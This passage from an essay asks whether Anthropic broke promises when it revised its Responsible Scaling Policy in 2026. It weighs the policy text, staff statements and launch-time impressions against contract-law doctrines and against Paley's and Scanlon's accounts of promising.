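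A defender of the text can reply that "we expect" introduces a prediction, and that Anthropic never wrote that it would loosen the policy only in an emergency. That is correct, so version 3.0 was within the company's powers. But Anthropic had told readers in the policy text itself to expect a different kind of change, so a critic can make this point without quoting any blog posts.

Strictly, version 3.0 had to comply with the amendment rules of the version it replaced, not those of the 2023 policy. Anthropic had already widened the exception for competitors in 2024. If each revision only has to satisfy the version before it, a company can replace any policy with any other through a few authorized revisions.

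### The parol evidence rule

Contract law has a doctrine that appears to support this view. Suppose Norwick signs a contract to supply monitoring software to a water utility by June. During the negotiations, a Norwick salesperson had said by email that the software would be ready in April and that training would be free. In May the utility still has no software, and it sues.

Under the parol evidence rule, if the court finds that both sides meant the contract as the final statement of what they agreed, the utility can't use the email to contradict the June date. If the court finds that they also meant the contract to be complete, the utility can't use the email to add free training either. Companies often make this intent clear with a merger clause, a sentence stating that the document is the entire agreement and replaces anything the parties said before.

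Ambiguous wording is an exception. If the contract promised delivery "by the start of the season", the utility could use the email to show that this meant April. Judges differ on how unclear the wording must be before they will consider outside evidence. They will also generally hear evidence that one side tricked the other into signing, whatever the contract says.

The rule fits an AI safety policy badly. It makes sense for a negotiated contract because the utility could have insisted on putting April in writing, and that it didn't suggests it gave up the point. Nobody outside Anthropic signed the RSP, and readers had no chance to ask for a clause. The policy also has no merger clause, and Anthropic referred readers to other material. In 2023 it wrote that it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" the framework that ARC Evals was developing, and the cover of the October 2024 version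 lists a web page with supplementary information.

Timing is also a problem, because the parol evidence rule only covers what people said before or when they signed, and most launch-time explanations come afterwards. Even a court that treated the RSP as a complete contract could at most exclude the announcement under this rule, not Amodei's speech in November 2023.

The exception for ambiguity weakens this view even more, because an Anthropic employee has said that the central word, "commitment", was unclear. Drake Thomas, who has worked on the company's pretraining team since October 2024, took something close to the text-only view in a statement that Zvi reproduced. He wrote that Anthropic abides by what it says in its published policies and that people should criticize it loudly if it fails to. But he also wrote that the early versions of the RSP had "huge decision-critical ambiguities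 you could drive a truck through", and that no version had made it particularly clear what a commitment was, how to interpret one in a document that the company expected to amend, or what was at stake in violating one.

Thomas was answering Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had asked when Anthropic decided that its commitments weren't firm. Thomas thought the question assumed more formality than there had been. He wrote that there was no secret internal RSP with clearer footnotes, "just a bundle of authorial intent and something-like-case-law", along with a sense of what reasonable decisions would be and some slow-moving drafts of clearer policies.

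Authorial intent and case law are both outside the text. If Anthropic's staff needed them to work out what the company had committed to, it is hard to see why everyone else shouldn't use them too. Under the exception for ambiguity, what the drafters said at launch would be admissible as evidence of what the disputed word means. Thomas arrived a year after version 1.0, so he is a better witness to how staff later used the policy than to what its drafters meant.

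### Whether a revisable commitment is a commitment

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, is the commenter who recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the RSP bound the company to a mast. He concedes that the policy, "in its exact words", always allowed revision, but he objects that this leaves the policy with very little force. If Anthropic can change the conditions for pausing whenever it likes, it will pause only if its leaders still think pausing is a good idea when the time comes, and they could have done that without a policy.

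Habryka made this argument to Evan Hubinger, who had told a critic years earlier that the RSP was very clear about when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the critic had been wrong to say the policy didn't state its conditions. He agreed that Anthropic could later change those conditions, but considered that a separate matter. Habryka thought that if Anthropic could change them, the honest answer to the critic would have been that the RSP didn't commit Anthropic to anything, and that readers should treat it as an internal document published for transparency.

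Norwick shows why the objection is serious. Suppose whenever Norwick's testers warn that the next model will be dangerous, the board drops the safeguard the model would need, publishes the new policy and then releases the model. The policy would never delay a release, even though Norwick always complied with it.

Lawyers call a promise illusory if the person making it is completely free not to keep it. But some American courts enforce promises that one side can change, such as terms in an employee handbook, as long as that side has to give notice and can't apply changes retroactively. Anthropic's promise to publish changes before acting on them is such a notice requirement. It would stop Norwick from releasing a model first and rewriting the policy afterwards. Under this requirement, a company also has to give up its commitment in public, where people can object. Zvi, who thinks Anthropic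 broke its promises, was still glad that it said so in advance.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky responds to objections like Habryka's by arguing that the policy was difficult to revise. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. He wants revision to take some effort, though less than it took him. On this account, the RSP was a commitment in the way a constitution is, because people can amend it only with effort.

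A year of effort shows that this revision was hard to agree on or hard to write, but not that Anthropic would find it hard to make a smaller change quickly. In May 2025, while Karnofsky was working on version 3.0, the company both narrowed its ASL-3 security standard and activated its ASL-3 protections. The formal barriers are also fairly low, because the 2023 text required the board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but not to get its consent. Most of the friction Karnofsky describes came from inside the company, and outsiders can't measure it or ensure that it lasts.

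Hatfield-Dodds rejected the suggestion that Anthropic had merely followed the formal steps of an update because the old policy had become too burdensome. He objected that following version 2 "would not actually lead to good outcomes". He added that a bad update might cross another of his red lines by making him think that Anthropic was harmful overall or that its leaders lacked integrity. This is a sensible way to distinguish Anthropic from Norwick, but it requires judging the company's reasons and character, and the policy text isn't enough to do that.

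The disagreement soon extended to version 3.0 of the policy. When Thomas wrote that Anthropic was "committed" to certain reports under it, Habryka told him to say "intending" instead. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy", and Zvi sided with Habryka. Another commenter suggested "Anthropic's policy is to do X", reasoning that publicly adopting a policy means more than stating an intention but doesn't imply that the policy can't change. If only the text binds, Thomas's phrase seems the most accurate, because it describes an obligation that holds while a version is in force and ends when the company replaces it, although most people take "committed" to mean much more than that.

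### Answering for the impression

Some people accept that the text governs but still hold the company responsible for what it led people to believe. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, took this position well before version 3.0, in a review on the LessWrong page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. He wrote it after the Seoul summit of May 2024, when Meta and xAI still had no safety policies. He is the commenter who warned that Anthropic's launch sentence about pausing might be technically true and still mislead people.

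Greenblatt was thinking mainly of people working on AI safety, some of whom took the sentence to mean that Anthropic would stop until its safeguards were good enough. He expected that it would not, partly because Anthropic could revise the policy. Anthropic also had not yet written its requirements for ASL-4, the level at which he thought AI might threaten human survival, so nobody could know whether they would be sufficient. The ASL-3 protections were vague, and there was no independent process for checking that the remaining risk was low.

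He wanted Anthropic's leaders to tell employees, and ideally the public, how likely the company was to abandon its commitments in order to stay competitive. He suggested that the policy itself could explain that it described what a responsible developer would do if it could do so and still keep up with competitors. He was not asking Anthropic to pause. He thought that going ahead was probably the better choice for a relatively responsible company, and he considered other developers' policies substantially worse.

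Both sides can use this review. Greenblatt saw from reading the policy that Anthropic could revise it to remove the pause, so the text did disclose that possibility. But he also believed that many Anthropic employees hadn't thought about the matter and expected the company to be more cautious than was plausible. If people inside the company misunderstood the policy, it is hard to expect outside readers to understand it from the text alone. One reply raised the concern that Anthropic might respond to such criticism by making fewer statements.

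Thomas later accepted much of the criticism. He wrote that Anthropic's general manner, many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 and "much of the v1.0 text" had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they are in version 3.0, and more ironclad than he now thinks made sense. He said this "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism", and counted himself among the employees who had acted poorly. He still considered the February 2026 revision an improvement, and located the fault in how the company had talked in those years. On that view, the company owes people candor about the old impression, perhaps something to those who relied on it, and more careful language in future, but not a pause.

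Hatfield-Dodds's red line allows the same distinction, since it covers misleading the public as well as violating the policy. A second commenter pressed him on this, guessing that most people had understood the promise as "we won't do this" and not as "we won't do this unless we publicly change our mind first", and that Anthropic could easily have corrected them. The commenter thought Hatfield-Dodds had to concede that the company had misled people, show that the public had understood the weaker meaning, or deny that a firm commitment implies a promise not to revise it away.

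The last of these is the most promising for someone who thinks only the text binds. Williams and Freund, who had no part in writing the policy, read it in roughly this way. They describe Anthropic as having committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, and they list regular updates among its other commitments, apparently without finding the two inconsistent. But this reading shows only that Anthropic was free to end the commitment. It doesn't support the claim that the company never made one.

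Thomas also mentions the version 1.0 text, which makes the strong impression harder to attribute to careless remarks outside the policy. In the current version, Anthropic calls the RSP "our voluntary framework" and says it always intended the policy to be a living document. The 2023 text supports this, since Anthropic wrote in its opening paragraph that the framework would "evolve over time". But in the same sentence, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment to a concrete framework" and said it wanted to establish "clear expectations and accountability".

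## The view that a company is bound by what it told people at launch

In 2023, Anthropic's leaders and staff chose to describe the company's policy as a set of commitments. Critics argue that the company gained recruits, goodwill and gentler criticism as a result, and that it can't keep those benefits while telling people in 2026 that they should have read the amendment clause.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, listed the benefits Anthropic got from its commitments in an exchange with Drake Thomas that Zvi reproduces. He claimed that Anthropic and its staff had presented the commitments as firmer than they proved to be, and had used them to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation. He thought the commitments might also have attracted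 safety-minded investors, but said he couldn't yet confirm it. In his view, the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when circumstances are unfavorable.

Thomas accepted part of this. He expected that staff had sometimes used the policy to dismiss critics. He wrote that it "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though a smaller one than talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. He disagreed about regulation because he thought the early commitments were meant to show governments that such rules could work. He wouldn't comment on fundraising, except to point out that Anthropic's first major investment round came well before the RSP.

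Zvi describes something closer to a bargain. Many people who feared that AI could kill everyone treated the RSP as a compromise that let Anthropic keep building models for now because it had promised to stop later if it couldn't meet its conditions. If that's right, these people gave up some of their opposition in exchange for that promise, and Anthropic withdrew the promise after they had done so.

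This view does not imply that Anthropic has to pause now. Oliver Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it, given what it is trying to do. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling, but not because of the RSP. He claims that Anthropic made a promise and broke it, and that people should hold it accountable for that.

### What staff told Habryka

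In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so he couldn't steer toward the Sirens.

By his account, employees made these remarks when he asked them about what he saw as an earlier broken promise. Many of them disputed that Anthropic had ever made it. In almost every conversation, they contrasted that vague promise with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment. They told him he should hold the company to the policy's thresholds.

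Habryka gives the most detail about security. Employees told him they aimed to protect Anthropic's models from state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't. He thought this goal was unachievable and predicted that Anthropic would weaken the requirement before having to meet it. He says almost every employee he spoke to dismissed this, and many people told him to defer to Jason Clinton, who led the company's security work. Holden Karnofsky now writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he sees no plausible way to reach that level of security in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down about as much.

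Habryka also reports that no employee told him Anthropic would follow the policy only if other companies adopted similar ones. At most, he says, employees told him they would revise it as they learned what an effective policy looked like.

Habryka is a longtime critic of Anthropic and doesn't name most of the employees. But he exempts Karnofsky, who he says was always clear and consistent with him about the policy. Some of the written record fits Habryka's account. Replying in 2023 to the critic who asked when Anthropic would actually pause, Evan Hubinger wrote that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy, and complained of "exceedingly lazy takes". Zac Hatfield-Dodds marked his agreement with Hubinger's comment.

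Thomas considers the quotation a bad example. Hubinger's defense was that he was only describing the text, and Habryka answered with an analogy. Suppose a LessWrong user worries that the site might pass private messages to outsiders, and Habryka replies that the privacy policy clearly rules this out and that the user can't have read it. A week later, he changes the policy and sends the messages. He could hardly defend himself by saying that he had only described the policy as it then was. The analogy is unfair to Anthropic in one respect, since the company waited more than two years and announced the change before relying on it. But it shows that someone who asks what a company would actually do, and hears that its commitment is very clear, will normally take that as an answer about the company's future behavior.

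### Paley's rule for ambiguous promises

In *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785), the English clergyman and philosopher William Paley considered the similar question of which meaning a promiser has to honor when a promise can mean more than one thing.

Paley concludes, by elimination, that a promise has the meaning that the promiser believed the other person was accepting. He rejects the meaning that the promiser privately intended, because people could then raise expectations that they never meant to satisfy. He also rejects the meaning that the other person actually understood, because a promiser could then end up with obligations that he had never meant to take on.

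Paley's example is the conqueror Temures, now usually called Timur or Tamerlane, who promised the garrison of Sebastia that he would shed no blood if they surrendered. They surrendered, and he buried them all alive. He had kept his word literally, and in the sense he had privately intended. But he knew the soldiers thought he was promising to spare their lives, so under Paley's rule he had to spare them.

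People in 2023 could have understood the pause commitment in at least two ways. On the firm reading, Anthropic would pause when its safeguards fell behind, and would drop this commitment only in an emergency. On the weak reading, it would pause unless it had publicly changed the commitment first. Paley's rule holds Anthropic to the reading its leaders thought their audience had accepted. If they believed people had accepted the firm reading, they owed people the firm promise, even if they had privately meant the weak one and the text allowed it. If they believed people understood the weak reading, version 3.0 broke no promise. If they never considered the matter, the rule doesn't give a clear answer.

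The best evidence would be drafts and internal messages from 2023, which Anthropic has not published. The public evidence is mixed. The announcement called the commitments a "current best guess", which suggests Anthropic expected readers to anticipate changes. But Anthropic singled out the pause commitment when it wrote to the British government, and it would have had little reason to do so if it thought officials would see the commitment as easy to withdraw.

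Paley also held that someone who knowingly raises an expectation by their conduct can be bound as strictly as if they had made an express promise. So it wouldn't help Anthropic much to show that the firm impression came from its general manner rather than from particular sentences.

The other point helps the company more. Paley thought that a promise does not bind if both sides understood it to rest on an assumption that turns out to be false. For example, a father who promises his estate to a nephew because he has heard that his only son died abroad is not bound if the son is alive. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, whom Zvi quotes, said the company had misjudged how favorable the environment for policy and coordination would be by 2026. Paley's rule would excuse Anthropic only if its audience had understood in 2023 that the promise depended on such an environment, or if Anthropic had believed that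 they understood this. Hubinger's post from October 2023 gives this argument some support, because government regulation was the second step of his plan, but Habryka's testimony counts against it.

### Scanlon on assurance

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that promises are binding because people value assurance. They often want to be sure of what someone else will do, he argues, and a person who deliberately gives them this assurance takes on a duty to them.

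On his account, the duty arises when the promiser intentionally leads someone to expect them to do something, knows that the other person wants to be assured of it, acts in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to think that this has worked. Both of them must also know all this about each other. The promiser must then do as promised unless the other person agrees to release them or there is some special justification. The duty doesn't depend on the other person having lost anything.

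Habryka's conversations with Anthropic's employees are better evidence of how they talked than an example of them wronging someone. He went to them because he thought an earlier assurance had failed, so they knew he wanted another. If they told him to hold the company accountable, they were presumably trying to give him one. But Habryka also says he kept telling people that Anthropic would change its security requirements, so staff could hardly have thought they had reassured him about those.

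Scanlon's account is harder to apply to a published policy. Anthropic was addressing customers, governments, competitors and safety researchers at once. Customers mostly wanted to know that Claude would remain available, and the announcement reassured them about that. People worried about catastrophe wanted to know that the company would stop if it had to. To show that Anthropic owed this second group a duty, a critic would need evidence that it wrote or spoke about pausing to reassure them. Hubinger's post comes close, since he wrote it for people campaigning for a pause, but not on the company's behalf.

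Being released from a promise is also difficult here, because Anthropic couldn't ask everyone who had read its announcement to let it off, as one person can ask another. A defender might say that readers had consented in advance by accepting a policy with an amendment clause. That works for readers who knew about the clause and understood how much it allowed, but not for someone who asked an employee about pausing and heard only about the mast.

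Anthropic might instead claim a special justification, for example that pausing alone would make the world less safe. Karnofsky believes something like this, and Scanlon's account allows for such a justification. But a company that justifies breaking a promise this way accepts that it made one.

### Whose meaning prevails in contract law

American contract law has a rule for when two sides understood the same words differently. It appears in section 201 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow.

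Suppose Norwick, the invented AI company, promises a water utility "round-the-clock support". Norwick means a chatbot, but the utility thinks it is getting engineers. Before signing, the utility's manager writes to Norwick that she is glad there will be a person to call at night. Under section 201, the utility's meaning prevails, because Norwick now knows what the utility means and the utility doesn't know that Norwick means a chatbot.

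The same result follows if Norwick didn't know but had reason to know, as long as the utility had no reason to know what Norwick meant. If neither side knew or had reason to know what the other meant, neither has to accept the other's meaning, and there may be no contract.

The RSP is not a contract with its readers, so the rule applies only by analogy. It would help critics in one way, by letting them rely on what Anthropic had reason to know without proving what its leaders believed. Karnofsky's concession about the mast helps them, since Anthropic had reason to notice an impression that was easy to get. He added that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, though he was speaking for himself and about a period before he joined.

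However, the "reason to know" version of the rule protects only readers who had no reason to know of Anthropic's weaker meaning. Anthropic had linked to the full policy, which included an amendment clause, so anyone who read it had some reason to know that the commitment could change, even if the prediction of mostly incremental updates suggested otherwise. Critics would have a stronger case if they could prove that Anthropic actually knew how people understood the promise. Then it would be enough that those people did not actually know what the company meant, even if they could have found out. So what Anthropic knew in 2023 matters under the legal rule, as it does under Paley's.

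### How readers understood the policy in autumn 2023

People's memories of what they believed in 2023 are unreliable now that they know what happened next. One reader raised this problem, hindsight bias, in the dispute under Zvi's post over Yudkowsky's prediction. Comments posted in autumn 2023 avoid it.

Many of those commenters were already skeptical, including Habryka. He argued that Anthropic could work through its list of security measures whenever it liked and then carry on scaling, which he would not call a pause. When Hubinger insisted that Anthropic had committed to a scaling pause under certain circumstances, Habryka replied that this was "only barely denotatively true but not connotatively". In *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?*, he worried about the term itself and suspected a motte-and-bailey, in which people promote a bold claim and retreat to a modest one when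 challenged. He thought people were confusing Anthropic's actual policy with the ideal policy that ARC Evals had in mind.

Another commenter, replying to Hubinger's post, called the commitments vague and said the plan for more dangerous models amounted to a request for trust. The commenter feared that policymakers would come away with "a misleadingly positive impression". The comment also claimed that Anthropic's policy let it break its commitments if it feared losing the race to a less careful competitor, but the 2023 exception was much narrower. So within weeks of the launch, at least one attentive reader thought the promise was weaker than the text made it.

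A third commenter suggested that companies publish two policies, one for what they would do alone and a stricter one for what they would do if other companies or countries agreed to it. Hubinger, who noted that he wasn't a lawyer, thought that antitrust law currently made this impossible. Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement in the two columns of version 3.0, which would have prevented much of the dispute if it had been in place in 2023.

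Zvi was in between. In late 2023, he praised Anthropic's promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But he thought the policy lacked hard commitments to pause training, for much the same reason that Habryka did.

Others defended the policy. One replied that a conditional pause is supposed to make a company stop only until it meets the standard, so a company that is ready early never has to stop. This person agreed that the ASL-4 part was an IOU.

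Habryka and Hubinger had also set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would make Anthropic pause. At one point that autumn, traders gave a 35% chance of a pause lasting at least a month, and one skeptic wrote that this had made him take the security commitment more seriously. Habryka points out that the market had no exception for Anthropic changing its policy. By April 2026, according to Zvi, the estimate was close to zero. The 35% estimate suggests that traders thought the policy might constrain the company. It doesn't show what they thought Anthropic had promised, since they might have expected the company to have its safeguards ready on time.

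Most of these doubts were about whether the conditions were strict or complete enough. Only a few people worried that Anthropic would remove or reinterpret them. Someone who complains that a condition is too easy to meet still assumes that the company will have to meet it. The comments therefore give some support to aysja's doubt that most people would have predicted the removal of the pause commitment, but less to the idea that people trusted the commitment to produce a pause. The commenters also read safety policies closely and argued about them online, so they are a poor guide to what an official or a job applicant would have understood.

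### The request for specifics

In the same comment, under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, aysja wrote that Anthropic had broken a meaningful promise that people had relied on in "making career decisions". Karnofsky guessed there was some truth in such claims, but was surprised by how few details he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. He had mostly seen the one quotation from Hubinger, which Hubinger says people have misrepresented. He couldn't recall coming across this kind of thing himself, though he had only been at Anthropic for about a year.

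This was a fair question, because aysja hadn't named anyone. The first reply didn't name anyone either. It argued that changing a project's direction is different from making safety commitments and then violating them.

People offered more evidence elsewhere, especially about who said what. It includes Hubinger's comments, Habryka's conversations, and a statement by Ruben Bloom, which Zvi quotes, that Anthropic employees justified working there by pointing first to the company's supposed promise not to push the frontier and later to the RSP. Thomas's admission that he and other employees had made the commitments sound too firm is particularly good evidence because it reflects badly on him and his employer.

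The evidence about who acted on the promise is weaker. Habryka says he often argued that China would steal any powerful model an American company built, only to be told that this couldn't be right because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. He thinks some people chose the wrong strategy as a result. A commenter who had discussed this level of security with funders and policy groups had never heard anyone mention the RSP. Habryka replied that he meant leaders in the effective altruism movement and safety researchers who didn't specialize in security. Neither gave names.

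Habryka also claimed that about 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety had gone to plans based on if-then commitments, including the work of METR and Apollo Research, another organization that tests AI models. Karnofsky disagreed. He pointed out that interest in testing models came before if-then commitments and had other justifications, and he thought that most people in AI safety worked on neither. Habryka later conceded that he had overstated some of the proportions, and estimated that the RSP accounted for perhaps 15% to 20% of the work at Anthropic. Even if the 60% figure were right, it would mostly show that people had bet on an idea about regulation, which many of them could have done without believing anything Anthropic said about its own plans.

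Some people say they never relied on the promise. One commenter wrote that many people had become more nervous about working for Anthropic because they now trusted its decisions less, and that almost none of them had expected it to pause unless it had a clear lead. I.M.J. McInnis, a critic whom Zvi quotes, said the weakening of the RSP was already "priced in". But a reader commenting on Zvi's post wrote that they had been badly wrong about the company and no longer took anything it publishes at face value.

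So far, no named person in these discussions has said that without the pause commitment they would not have joined Anthropic, or would have criticized it publicly. Such people may exist. Those who joined have colleagues and valuable shares to think about before speaking up, and someone who decides not to write a critical article leaves no evidence of the decision. But without their accounts, the claim that people were harmed by relying on the promise is plausible but lacks a specific example.

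How much this matters depends on what critics are trying to prove. Section 90 of the *Restatement* lets courts enforce some promises because people relied on them, even without a contract, and such a claim would need the details Karnofsky requested. Paley and Scanlon don't require anyone to have suffered a loss. Their accounts depend on who gave the assurance, what the speaker said and what the speaker knew about the listeners. Critics can cite evidence for at least what staff said, including Hubinger's comments and Thomas's admission as well as Habryka's memory.

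## The view that early policies should be read by their purpose

Holden Karnofsky wants people to judge a revised safety policy by whether the changes are good, without presuming that loosening a commitment is wrong. His argument rests on the claim that companies adopted these policies as experiments to get certain results. If so, a company can change its methods, even a promise to pause, and still be doing what it set out to do.

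Karnofsky helped METR, then called ARC Evals, develop the idea and pitch it to companies in 2023, but he was not at Anthropic when it wrote its policy. He began spending a lot of time advising the company on the policy about a year later, and joined full-time in January 2025.

### Karnofsky's three goals

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky lists the goals he had in 2023. One was to pressure companies to build safeguards. A company that has publicly called a model unsafe without certain protections will be embarrassed to lack them, so it will work hard to have them ready. Another was to create a testbed for regulation, since governments could more easily require practices that companies had already tried. He hoped these practices would be the minimum that regulators required if political support turned out to be strong, though they might be the best anyone could get if it was weak.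 He also wanted people to reach a shared understanding of which AI capabilities were dangerous and what to do about them.

He says neither the pressure nor the testbed required ironclad commitments, and a voluntary pause was "not a core goal". He thought such policies might lead a few developers far ahead of the rest to slow down somewhat, but this was never a major part of his hopes. He says getting responsible companies to slow down alone is not part of his model of RSPs, and wasn't then.

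Anthropic's work on blocking requests for help with chemical and biological weapons is the best evidence that a policy can be useful without causing a pause. Engineers had to build filters into the company's products, other staff had to deal with customers whom the filters blocked by mistake, and partners selling access to Claude had to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have got this far without something very much like the RSP.

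Anthropic did all this while its policy still contained the commitment to pause, so the example can't show that the policy would have worked as well without that commitment. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from everyone knowing that the company's leaders had publicly adopted the goal, but he concedes that embarrassment is a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training.

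One commenter guessed that Karnofsky had never thought Anthropic should pause alone, but had wanted its policy to say it would because that would create useful pressure. If that is right, the policy's purpose is a reason to take its words at face value, since the pressure depends on people believing them. Suppose engineers at Norwick, the invented AI company, work weekends on their filters because they believe the model can't be released without the filters. If they knew the board would release it anyway, they might well stop working weekends.

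### METR's introduction and its escape clause

METR published its introduction to RSPs on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy, and the introduction supports much of Karnofsky's list. METR wrote that a developer adopting an RSP is promising to get its safeguards working before it scales past a dangerous point. METR hoped that companies' experience with voluntary policies would help governments and standards bodies write better rules. It expected RSPs to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry.

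But pausing was central to how the policies would work. METR argued to the worried group that, with accurate tests, the policies would "halt AI development in cases where we do see dangerous capabilities". It suggested that a company could commit to an indefinite pause for AI that might cause human extinction. METR also wanted adopting an RSP to be a "strong and reliable signal" of how likely a developer was to notice that scaling had become too dangerous and to react appropriately. A policy can be a reliable signal only if outsiders can use it to predict what the company will do.

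The introduction also changed during its first month. A copy posted on a forum on 28 September, ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies*, preserves the original opening, which called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe. On 26 October, METR edited the opening because readers worried that it would seem to present RSPs as a good substitute for regulation. In the new version, METR says it expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient and regards RSPs as a first step. The revised introduction is still good evidence of what METR thought that autumn, but the earliest readers saw a more hopeful opening.

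METR also discussed the danger that careful companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. Its solution was the escape clause, for a developer that considered its rivals' scaling unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways to prevent it, including intensive campaigning for regulation. Even then, the developer might continue scaling only "in some scenarios".

Invoking the clause came with duties. The developer would have to:

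- keep working with governments on immediate limits to scaling for all developers, including itself;
- tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe;
- make clear that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe;
- accept accountability for the decision to go ahead.

Suppose a rival is about to release, without filters, a model that can break into water utilities, and Norwick's filters aren't ready either. Under METR's clause, Norwick could continue only if its efforts to get the government to act had failed. It would then have to tell the government that its own model was dangerous too, and ask for limits on both companies.

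Anthropic made no such declaration in February 2026. Karnofsky wrote that he did not think current AI systems posed a high risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic was revising its policy before it needed an escape clause. He considered keeping the old policy until that point, but thought two incompatible plans would confuse staff. He also expected invoking the clause to alarm nobody.

Karnofsky's reason is what he calls the "grey zone". A company may become unable to show that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial and other efforts, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks METR's wording reflected an overestimate of how much tests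 would reveal, of how willing policymakers would be to assume that AI was dangerous, or of both.

This may be a good reason to drop the public declaration, but Karnofsky presents it as hindsight. It doesn't change the clause's purpose in 2023, when METR wanted any company that scaled unsafely to admit it.

### Whether an outside designer can fix the meaning

Anthropic's 2023 exception covered an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly, and was much narrower than METR's clause. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's policy always included language about revising key commitments if other developers "aren't adhering to similar commitments". This fairly describes the competitor clause added in October 2024 but overstates what the first version allowed. A company's rivals could all have lacked safety policies without the company facing the emergency Anthropic described.

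There is little evidence that Anthropic knew about METR's clause and deliberately chose a stricter one. METR published its introduction after Anthropic's policy. It had been consulting several parties by then, but the public record doesn't show whether Anthropic's drafters had seen the clause. Either way, Anthropic published the narrower exception, and readers had no reason to assume that METR's broader one also applied.

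METR's purposes still have some bearing on Anthropic's policy. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its expertise and said the organization's framework had "inspired our approach". So it is reasonable to consider what METR was trying to achieve where Anthropic's wording is unclear, but much less reasonable to use METR's aims to override something Anthropic stated clearly. If Norwick copies its water-utility rule from a consultant's template and publishes it as a commitment, the utilities will rely on what Norwick published, even if the consultant thought of the rule as a target.

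METR's contributors may not have shared a single purpose either. METR credited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with much of the intellectual content and design, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. It also said that views on regulation and pauses varied within the organization. Karnofsky asks readers to treat the three goals as his own thinking and not METR's "or anyone else's".

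### What Karnofsky wrote before the dispute

In his October 2023 essay *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development immediately and enforce the pause with regulation. Since many people disagreed, he supported RSPs as a compromise. He thought regulation would still be necessary, and liked the idea of someone making a first attempt that others could improve. He also worried that weak rules would lead cautious people to drop out of AI development while others raced ahead. These views fit the account he gave in 2026.

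A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought Karnofsky had changed his position, because he had hoped in the essay for "a much broader consensus around conditional pausing". Karnofsky replied that the next sentence was about how this consensus would help bring about regulation. He argued, correctly for that passage, that if he had been hoping for voluntary pauses, he would have written that the consensus made those more likely.

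Near the end of the essay, however, he wrote that if there was little political support for strict regulation, it would be a major benefit for industry standards to include conditional pauses. By 2026 he believed that political support had fallen well short of his hopes, yet he led the work to remove Anthropic's conditional pause. This is not a direct contradiction, because an industry standard is different from a promise by one company. But in 2023 he saw a use for conditional pauses even if governments failed to act.

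His Carnegie Endowment paper of September 2024 supports him in several ways, though it was published too late to be a launch-time explanation of the 2023 policy. It did appear well before the dispute over version 3.0. He wrote that the two main benefits of if-then commitments were developing a possible framework for regulation and helping companies plan which safeguards they would need by when. He warned readers not to expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from "racing toward large commercial opportunities". He also suggested a looser escape clause than METR's. It would let a developer stop following its commitments if someone who wasn't following them was close to building more capable models. He mentioned METR's duties only in a footnote.

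Critics point to Karnofsky's definition of an if-then commitment, which includes the words "if needed, we will delay". One commenter thought it would be odd if this meant that a company would delay unless others weren't delaying. Someone else replied by quoting the escape clause from later in the paper. But Karnofsky wrote that policies "can" contain such a clause, so a reader would have to check whether each company had included one.

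Karnofsky also wrote in the paper that Anthropic's policy "commits to pause AI deployment and development as needed", and quoted the passage on pausing from the second page of the 2023 text. Oliver Habryka, who considered Karnofsky consistent, said he hadn't seen Karnofsky write about how committed he thought Anthropic was to its thresholds, but this statement comes close. Even in 2026, Karnofsky wrote that it made no sense to be committed to pausing "in the way that the old RSP implies".

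So Karnofsky and his critics disagree less about the words than it first appears. Like them, he read the old policy as containing a commitment to pause, but he didn't think pausing was the policy's main purpose. His account of the purpose helps explain why he was willing to give up the commitment, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic never made one.

### Changing the safeguards or the structure

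aysja had objected that people expected changes to the safeguards, not the removal of the if-then commitments. In aysja's view, those commitments were the main safety reason for having RSPs, at least as many people understood the policies. Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023) had similarly called "evaluation-gated scaling" the central idea, meaning that test results would determine whether a company could scale further.

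Karnofsky replied that other major projects he had worked on ended up almost unrecognizable from the original pitch. He says that, if asked in 2023, he would have predicted something similar for RSPs, because a completely new kind of risk management should change dramatically. He says he would never have agreed that only the details would change.

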